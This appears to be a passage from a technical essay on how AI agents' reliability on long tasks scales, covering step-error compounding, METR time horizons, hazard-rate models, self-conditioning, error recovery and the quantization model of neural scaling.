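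A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that this wasn't quite right. If x is the accuracy on one step, the success rate over k steps is x^k, which is a polynomial in x. The faster-than-linear growth is in the length of the longest feasible task, which is k = log(c)/log(x), where c is the required success rate. Goel agreed and corrected the post.

A large relative improvement in success can still be worthless. When step accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, success on a 100-step task rises from 13% to 37%. On a 1,000-step task, success rises about 25,000-fold, but the model still succeeds only about four times in 100,000. The step horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is a fairer measure of the progress, and it rises from 34 to 69 steps.

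nostalgebraist also suggested working with the log-odds of success on a step instead of its accuracy. This removes the problem of the ceiling. At high accuracy the log-odds are nearly −ln ε, so H is about 0.69 times e raised to the log-odds, and a steady rise in log-odds gives exponential growth in length.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide that defines e as the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces posts in which LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He thinks the solution is a model that doesn't write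 one token after another. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still considers large language models essentially a dead end.

LeCun is right that for any fixed per-step error rate e, the chance of success tends to zero as tasks get longer, but for a task of any fixed length, that chance also tends to 100% as e falls toward zero. A model needs an error rate below about 0.07% per step to have an even chance of finishing a 1,000-step task, and the formula doesn't show whether training will achieve that. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and says the dispute is over whether the errors of trained systems guided by a checker are independent and impossible to recover from, as the formula assumes.

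### Counting steps when the plan is given

Goel then joined a team that measured step horizons directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave the model all the knowledge and the whole plan for a task, so that it could fail only in carrying out the plan. A dictionary paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total, without writing out its intermediate steps.

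They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

A constant failure rate of about 4.5% per turn would give a horizon of 15 turns, which is hard to reconcile with an almost perfect first turn. Part of the explanation may be that the first turn is easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy the number it looks up. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy kept falling over later turns.

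Larger models completed longer tasks in both families, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. The team saw no sign of diminishing gains from size, but they chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

They also tested the parts of the task separately and found that the models had difficulty carrying a value forward while doing something else. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly, even over many turns. When they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

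### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Accuracy might fall during a run because the history gets longer, or because it comes to contain the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain wrong totals at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Adding wrong totals to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size didn't reduce this effect, which the team calls self-conditioning. The team suggests it occurs because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another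 wrong sum.

Self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons, because the step horizon counts only error-free runs. A run fails at its first mistake, before that mistake can lead to others. The effect matters for tasks where the model can recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely as the model tries to do so.

"Thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before answering, did not show the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may direct a model toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or the model may benefit from starting each turn afresh, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Gemma3, without that training,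 still showed the effect when asked to reason step by step.

Other remedies worked less well. When told to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the check itself. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped more, but it suits only tasks like this one, where the latest total contains everything the model needs.

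### How far the 2025 frontier models got

In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues put all the words into a single turn and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words, while thinking models did far better. The last column of the table below shows the failure rate that would produce each result if the step-horizon formula held exactly.

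| Model | Steps in one turn, at 80% success | Implied failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At these rates, all four models would score above 99.8% on a one-step test, and it would take thousands of questions to tell them apart. Yet GPT-5 lasted 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This illustrates Goel's point that a barely noticeable difference on single steps becomes large over a long task.

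The exact numbers are less certain. The team ran only 20 to 50 trials per frontier model, and in 20 trials a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily succeed 14 times or 18. A thinking model can also catch mistakes before it answers, so the implied error rates count only the mistakes it didn't correct. In theory, a neural network could also learn to add a list in parallel rather than step by step. The team therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which probably have no such shortcut, and found a similar pattern.

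Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Real agents have many possible actions and often several correct plans. They also read failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that judging whether a step in such a run was correct is subjective.

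### Later models and unequal steps

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later work has tested parts of these findings on related tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps with thinking turned off. At each step, the model numbered a record, added two integers and flagged any record code it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 total steps, and its addition errors did not clearly increase. But its failure rate at spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

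Serval found that the model made more errors later in the run because some of the later steps were harder, not because the model itself got worse. As the run went on, it became no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps back. The extra errors involved new codes that it wrongly flagged as old and codes from 150 or 300 steps back, most of which could appear only late in the run. In Serval's tests, as in those of Sinha and colleagues, larger Qwen3 models generally had lower failure rates.

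In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) included a newer frontier model, GPT-5.2, and ran it at low reasoning effort. Their main test was a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line in (n+1)² − 1 moves. The prompt contained the winning strategy. They called the model separately for each move and showed it only the current position, which ruled out self-conditioning.

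The error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few. The step-horizon formula still works when failure rates differ between steps, as long as each rate is small, because the rates add up. But a single step with a 50% failure rate lowers the chance of finishing as much as 69 steps with a 1% rate, so a task's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty. When Pushkin and Abbé put each move to a vote among repeated attempts, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle in 96% of runs and never solved the 255-move one. The hard moves also differed from model to model, so they can't all be hard because of the puzzle itself.

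### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The steps in most real work are hard to count, so METR measures a task's length by the time it takes a human. It then fits its time horizons to agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths. The LessWrong post *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* treats human time as a noisy measure of how many subtasks a task contains. On that view, if horizons lengthen exponentially, the share of subtasks a model fails must be shrinking exponentially.

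Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the step-horizon formula describes METR's agents, with minutes of human time in place of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given success so far. If it is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. This works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

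The curve fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. People didn't fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would put it at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%.

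In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long a task the model can finish, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k = 1, as in the half-life model, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. k hardly changed from one model to the next, and the progress came from increases in λ.

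### What a shape below 1 would imply

The quantity (t/λ)^k is the cumulative hazard, the total risk that builds up over a task of length t. Solving the Weibull formula for the length at which success equals s gives

T = λ·(−ln s)^(1/k)

If a better model halves the cumulative hazard at every length, its horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 2 when k = 1 and about 3.2 when k = 0.6. The gain is larger when k = 0.6 because the later minutes of a long task carry less risk than the earlier ones. If the hazard fell with compute at the same rate as reducible loss, each doubling of the horizon would take about 10 times the compute when k = 0.6, compared with 49 times when k = 1.

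| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in horizon when the cumulative hazard halves | 2× | 3.2× | 6.5× |
| Success on a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

Horizons are much shorter at the higher success rates in the lower rows. For an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50%, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, and the Weibull model with k = 0.6 gives three seconds. If horizons double at a steady pace, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about six doublings under the half-life model and about ten under the Weibull model. Users who can tolerate failures would therefore see rapid gains on long tasks long before users who need near-certainty.

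The bottom row shouldn't be taken literally, at least for people. It implies that a person with a 90-minute horizon has a 1% chance of failing a task that lasts six hundredths of a second. The Weibull curve may describe the middle of the data well and still be badly wrong about very short tasks. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and its 99% horizons are about 20 times as long. Ord considers horizons at 99% reliability deeply uncertain because the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

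### Why a falling curve may mislead

A more basic objection to reading k as a change in the hazard during a task is that METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each task. Its overall success rate is 72% on 10-minute tasks, 56% on 20-minute tasks, 41% on 40-minute tasks and 29% on 80-minute tasks. Under a single constant rate, each figure would be the square of the one before, so 56% would lead to 31%, then 10%. The curve falls more slowly because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the half with the longer half-life, so the hazard appears to decline even though it is constant on every task.

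Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is always compatible with a hazard that stays constant, or even rises, within each task. The comments on the LessWrong post include simpler explanations. Every task may include some difficulty that doesn't grow with length, such as understanding the instructions, and long tasks may be more repetitive or offer more ways to complete them.

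This also changes the forecast. If every task has its own constant hazard rate and a better model halves them all, each task becomes as easy as if it were half as long. The whole curve stretches by a factor of two, and the horizon doubles. The factor of 3.2 applies only if the risk actually falls as an agent works through a task.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed in two separate runs of a 30-minute task as in one run of a one-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard falls during a task, a model that reaches the second half of the long task is less likely to fail there than in the first half, so succeeding in both short runs is less likely than succeeding in the long one. If the hazard rises, succeeding in both short runs is more likely. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data, using 20 models from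 one and 33 from the other.

None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison. But when Zhao excluded tasks with estimated times and used only those that METR had timed people doing, the results pointed to a rising hazard for none of ten models. Zhao's median estimates for the strongest models imply that halving the hazard would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4.

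Those low factors are much less certain than the point about mixed tasks, which follows from simple arithmetic. Zhao's test assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. A rising hazard may also mean only that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths to find out. For now, a factor of two is a more cautious assumption than 3.2.

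### Recovering from mistakes

The simple formula counts an agent as finished at its first fatal error, but agents can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. Suppose a model catches and repairs a share r of its errors. The rate of fatal errors is then ε·(1 − r), and the step horizon becomes

H ≈ 0.69/(ε·(1 − r))

If a model makes errors at 1% of steps, its horizon is 69 steps if it repairs none of them, 139 if it repairs half and about 690 if it repairs 90%. Halving the error rate alone doubles the horizon, but also halving the share of errors left unrepaired quadruples it. If both rates fell with compute as reducible loss does, each doubling of the horizon would take seven times the compute, instead of the 49 times needed if only the error rate fell.

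Voting is a mechanical way to recover from errors. If three independent attempts at each step each have a 1% error rate, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. This gain depends on the attempts failing independently. Pushkin and Abbé found that the model kept making the same mistake on the hard moves of their puzzle, so more votes didn't help.

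Their own method has the model work out eight moves in advance whenever the votes disagree, so that the consequences can expose a bad move. OpenAI's o4-mini never solved the 195-move puzzle with voting alone, but solved it 76% of the time with the new method. They also found a favourable form of self-conditioning, in which GPT-5.2 tended to get the later moves of such a sequence right when the first was right.

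Models can be poor at noticing errors without an external check. Serval altered the ledger count by ten partway through a run, and Qwen3-8B continued from the false number in all 20 runs. When every later message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs. METR lists greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks among the likely causes of longer horizons, so newer agents may well be better at noticing their errors.

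*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together. Claude, an AI model, read each run and recorded where it first went wrong, which was typically less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

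These figures can't give a value for r, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs that recovered and succeeded. They do suggest that many failures were avoidable, since the information needed to prevent them was already there. Much of the improvement may come from the software around the model, which can check results, restore earlier versions of files and restart a stalled agent. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), agents increasingly rely on such software more than on the model's own reliability, and researchers find it hard to separate the two. A longer horizon alone is therefore weak evidence that the model itself makes fewer errors per step.

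## How the spread of task difficulty shapes overall progress

A horizon describes how far a model gets on one collection of tasks. Work as a whole contains thousands of kinds of task, and models begin to succeed at them at different levels of compute. Overall progress is therefore a sum of many single-task curves. Its shape depends mainly on the difficulty distribution, which is how many tasks models begin to succeed at for each level of compute.

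### Adding up single-task curves

Let x be the logarithm of compute, and let xᵢ be the threshold of task i, the level at which a model begins to succeed at it. If s gives the chance of success at a given distance from the threshold, the expected number of tasks a model can do is

N(x) = s(x − x₁) + s(x − x₂) + s(x − x₃) + …

When each single-task curve is steep, N(x) is the number of thresholds below x, and its slope is the density of thresholds at x. Overall progress against log compute therefore accelerates where thresholds get denser and slows where they get sparser.

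The table counts the tasks a model can do out of 100 whose thresholds all lie within a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

| Compute, relative to the start | Thresholds evenly spread | Thresholds bunched | Thresholds denser with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 100× | 40 | 10 | 9 |
| 1,000× | 60 | 90 | 22 |
| 10,000× | 80 | 98 | 48 |
| 100,000× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000× | 100 | 100 | 100 |

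Progress follows a straight line when the thresholds are evenly spread, and surges and then plateaus when they are bunched together. In the last column, each tenfold increase in compute adds about twice as many new tasks as the one before, so progress accelerates until the tasks run out. Someone who had seen only the first four rows could not tell that it was about to stop. The acceleration disappears when progress is measured against compute itself rather than its logarithm, because the last 52 tasks need ten times as much additional compute as the 26 before them.

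The table assumes that a model goes straight from failing a task to solving it. If each task instead followed the e^(−LT) formula with κ = 0.18, its success rate would rise so slowly that even 100 identical tasks would add at most 15 successes per tenfold increase. A surge therefore requires both steep single-task curves and thresholds that are close together. The acceleration in the last column depends less on this assumption, because while harder tasks remain, each tenfold increase presents the model with twice as many tasks in the same mixture of nearly solved and barely started.

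Benchmarks complicate this because people choose which tasks to include. If a benchmark is made of tasks that current models narrowly fail, scores will jump when the next model arrives, even if the thresholds for tasks across the economy are evenly spread.

### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth loss curve

The same sum can explain why loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A well-trained network learns the most useful skills first, and the frequency with which text calls on them follows a power law. Number the skills from most to least common, so that skill k helps to predict a fraction p_k of tokens:

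p_k = k^(−(α+1))/Z

where Z makes the fractions add up to 1. For a network that has learned the first n skills, the unlearned share U is the fraction of tokens that need a skill it lacks. Replacing the sum of the remaining fractions with an integral gives

U(n) ≈ n^(−α)/(α·Z)

With α = 1, for example, a network with ten skills has an unlearned share of 5.8%, and one with a hundred skills has 0.6%. Now suppose that a token's average loss is a if the network has the skill it needs and b if it doesn't. The total loss is

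L = a·(1 − U) + b·U = a + (b − a)·U

The loss has a floor of a, and the reducible loss, (b − a)·U, falls as n^(−α). Loss follows a power law even though the network learns each skill all at once.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with this structure. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Each subtask used a different set of three bits. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, with α = 0.4. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

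Nam, Fonseca and colleagues worked out the mathematics of a simplified version in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters in successive layers. Growth in either parameter speeds up growth in the other, so the skill's strength follows an S-curve over training time. A skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. They set one constant to match how a small network learned a single skill, and the model then predicted when a similar network would learn each of five skills. However, these skills are artificial and share nothing with each other, which makes the setting much simpler than language.

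If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, model size must grow in proportion to n. Learning the rarest of these skills takes training time proportional to 1/p_n, which grows as n^(α+1). Compute C is proportional to model size times training time, so it grows as n^(α+2), and reducible loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). Nam and colleagues prove this result for their model.

The measured exponents allow a rough check. The later Chinchilla fit, by Besiroglu and colleagues, sets α at 0.348.

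| | Model size | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, with α = 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Domino model, with α = 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.17 |
| Later Chinchilla fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 |

The quantization model underestimates the exponent for data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too, though it predicts the one for parameters well. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, assumes that a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. It fits these results better, but the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling. The power law also need not be assumed. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a network has to get over barriers to learn new skills, and an exponential distribution of barriers produces a power law in learning times.

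In all these models, each tenfold increase in compute adds more skills than the last. Under the quantization model, the number of skills grows as C^0.43, so ten times the compute gives 2.7 times as many skills, compared with 3.2 times as many under the Domino model. If all skills count equally, progress therefore follows the pattern in the last column of the first table, where thresholds get denser as log compute increases. Loss still falls ever more slowly because it weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict text, and the newer skills are rarer. Whether useful progress accelerates depends on how much those rare skills are worth. A rule of tax law that appears once in ten million tokens has almost no effect on average loss, but an accountant may need it every week.

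### Whether real models learn in steps

Evidence from language models is more mixed than evidence from artificial problems. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about ten million tokens for Pythia, a public family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They interpret this as a sign that most tokens depend on several skills. They also concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process.

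"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also tried to measure how often each skill is needed. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those that would change the network's parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. On a log-log plot, group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, while the scaling of Pythia's loss implied −1.08. The paper puts the uncertainty in the measured slope at 0.2 or more, so this is a very weak test. At a slope of −1.08, halving the unlearned share takes about 4,000 times as many skills, but at −1.24 it takes about 18 times as many.

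A much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. Loss on a token usually stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short interval, then settled on a lower plateau. Loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mostly on the token rather than on chance.

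The times of these drops followed a power law, with many early and progressively fewer later. The team then replaced each token's drop with the same average drop, timed to when that token's loss fell, and this still reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. That is a better test than adding up the individually fitted curves, which would resemble the overall curve whatever caused its shape. The team also shifted the training mix towards text whose tokens the model was ready to learn, and validation loss fell 11% faster.

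This supports the claim that smooth loss is a sum of localised steps, but not the claim that each step is one skill. The team fitted an S-curve to find the main drop in each token's loss, so they may have missed smaller improvements at other times. The drops also had similar widths whether they came early or late. In the model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that takes ten times as long to appear also takes ten times as long to complete, so that model can't be the whole explanation.

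### From missing skills to task length

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, provides a way to connect missing skills to METR's time horizons. He treats a task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool, part of which the model can't yet do. If each step needs one skill and fails exactly when the model lacks it, the per-step failure rate ε is the unlearned share of steps, and the step horizon becomes

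H ≈ 0.69/U

Sourbut is unsure why the unlearned share should shrink exponentially over time. His best guess is that developers feed their models exponentially growing amounts of relevant data, and that the failure rate falls as a power of that amount.

If he is right, progress won't transfer easily between fields. Developers can generate endless exercises in software and mathematics because computers can check the answers, but practising them would do little for medical discovery or dealing with people. He also expects horizons to lengthen more slowly soon. He suggests this kind of training may be growing tenfold a year, and that growth could fall back to fourfold and later to about 1.5-fold as companies run out of extra compute to buy. Under a power law, a horizon that doubles every seven months at tenfold growth would double every 12 months at fourfold growth and every 40 months at 1.5-fold.

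### Testing the link between missing skills and loss

The unlearned share of steps is proportional to reducible loss only if every missing skill raises the loss by the same number of nats each time it is needed, and work needs each skill as often as training text does. The second condition matters much more than the first, which matters fairly little. Michaud and colleagues tried a range of other assumptions about the size of these increases and still got exact or approximate power laws.

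If both assumptions hold, the horizon grows as C^κ and doubles only every 19 months, as in the simple step-horizon formula. METR's doubling time of seven months is 2.7 times shorter, so at least one assumption must be wrong, or something other than missing skills must be changing too. Fogelson and colleagues cite Whitfill and others (2025), who found a power law between horizon and training compute, but a power law alone doesn't show whether the theory is right, because the theory requires a particular exponent.

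One possible repair is to let work and text call on skills with different frequencies. Suppose the unlearned share of work steps falls as n^(−ω), while reducible loss R still falls as n^(−α). Then

H ∝ R^(−ω/α)

and a seven-month doubling time needs ω/α to be about 2.7. With α = 0.348, ω would be about 0.9, which means that work relies on rare skills much less than text does. This is plausible, since text is full of names and facts that few tasks need. But nobody has measured ω independently, and direct practice on tasks or better recovery from errors could explain the same doubling time.

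Repetitive tasks pose a different problem for the theory. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, every step needs the same few skills. If models failed only when they lacked a skill, each model would either fail at once or never fail. The models instead completed a limited number of steps before making a mistake, so some failures must be random errors in using skills that the model already has.

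A commenter on *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, the LessWrong copy of Sourbut's post, proposed checking whether a model that repeats the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If missing skills explained every failure, the model would either always succeed or always fail at a given task. The commenter said such an analysis points to a subset of hard tasks, some of which models never complete and some of which they complete occasionally. Sourbut agreed that some subtasks are at the threshold between failure and success, though he hadn't examined METR's data.

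Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found a related pattern in METR's results. He modeled the chance of success as e^(−S), where S is the summed surprise of the steps, and fitted a version in which models and tasks could differ. Under METR's own curve, groups of models did better or worse than predicted on the same tasks. Ududec's fit removed that pattern, but some groups of tasks were still easier or harder than predicted for the same models. Shared skills would produce such groups, but Ududec said he didn't yet know the cause.

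Models can also fail to use a skill they have. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as a task mixes more skills, partly because models keep using the skill from earlier steps when the next step requires a different one. In one case, a model followed a geometry calculation with another short numerical answer, although the next step required a long passage of writing. Among the strongest models, choosing the wrong skill roughly halved accuracy on that step.

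Task length itself also causes problems. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on long tasks composed from skills and measured how often they fixed a failure within seven further checks. The rate fell from 87.9% to 73.0% as the workload grew about sixteenfold. The unlearned share may still usefully summarize why varied tasks fail, but these results give little reason to expect it to follow pre-training loss closely.

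### How a few hard problems slow the average

Repeated attempts at the same problem reveal a difficulty distribution more directly. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. For a problem with a 1% success rate, that probability is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. If a set of problems has success rates evenly spread between 0% and 100%, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), which is about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. The chance that any one problem remains unsolved falls exponentially, but the average across the set follows a power law because the remaining problems are increasingly hard.

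Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this with Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law. When few problems remain unsolved, this quantity is close to the unsolved share. They proved that, under mild conditions, the power law has exponent b if and only if the density of problems with per-attempt success rate p scales as p^(b−1) near p = 0.

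A problem with success rate p typically takes around 1/p attempts to solve. The theorem therefore implies that each tenfold increase in attempts solves fewer new problems than the previous one, by a factor of 10^b, so progress slows when plotted against the log of attempts. Frequency-weighted skills in the quantization model become sparser in the same way.

The theorem is also useful for forecasting. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of success rates and then calculated the average curve from it. The relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of what they got by extrapolating the average curve directly. However, this curve is plotted against the number of attempts, and a longer training run may change the distribution itself.

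### Smooth averages over uneven tasks

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed team, shows that average progress can be regular even when progress on single tasks is not. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific problems, formal mathematics and games, and take a human expert 57 hours each on average. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours at a time, with feedback along the way. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely followed the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with time spent on the task in place of compute and a starting score of zero. The curve explained 99.8% of the variation, and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more tasks. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within one point out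 of 100.

The close fit is not very surprising. Many smooth curves would fit well, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over many tasks removes most of the jumps. Three other S-curves had nearly the same error (0.40 points, against 0.39), while a straight line in log time fit clearly worse (0.72). The data therefore support an S-shape in log time but barely distinguish between S-curves.

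The team's explanation is that each solved part of a task helps unlock others. Progress is then fastest when about half the task is done, because there is plenty to build on and still much to solve. A suitable spread of thresholds across tasks would produce the same average even if every task were solved in a single jump. The team says its law can fail when tasks have strong bottlenecks or very different midpoints.

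By the end of the runs, progress was slowing even against log time. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4 but only 4.1 between hours 4 and 8, although both intervals doubled the elapsed time. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined 71 tasks from EdgeBench and a similar benchmark, AutoLab. Average scores rose in every interval, but the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. A rising average can therefore hide that most of the remaining gains come from fewer and fewer cases.

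Newer models do learn faster within a run. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the points gained in two hours doubled about every three months among the leading models released from September 2025 to April 2026. Because scores can't exceed 100, this exponential growth can't last long on the same tasks. As with repeated attempts, none of these curves are plotted against training compute.

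### Sudden or gradual automation

The spread of task difficulty determines whether workers see AI take over a group of tasks within a year or improve slowly at nearly everything. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call these patterns crashing waves and rising tides. They tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task and collected over 60,000 ratings of the answers. The raters had experience in the relevant occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. An answer counted as a success if it would meet a manager's minimum standard without edits.

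The models succeeded 60% of the time, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. Each tenfold increase in the time a human needs lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the team analysed METR's data. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on 53% of tasks ten times as long with the survey's slope, and on 34% with METR's. In about half of the job families, length had no statistically detectable effect. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is the rising-tide pattern.

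The flat slope has an odd effect on horizons. If log-odds fall by β for each tenfold increase in length and rise by δ each year, the length a model can handle at a fixed success rate doubles every

0.30·β/δ years

The survey's figures imply a δ of about 0.36, so the doubling time is only 2.7 months. With METR's slope, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of 11 months. A short doubling time can therefore come from a weak link between task length and difficulty rather than from rapid progress. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They project that success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues, though they regard this as an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

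The researchers considered several explanations for the difference from METR's results. Excluding METR's shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope, and measurement error could explain the gap only if raters' estimates of task length were typically off by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers.

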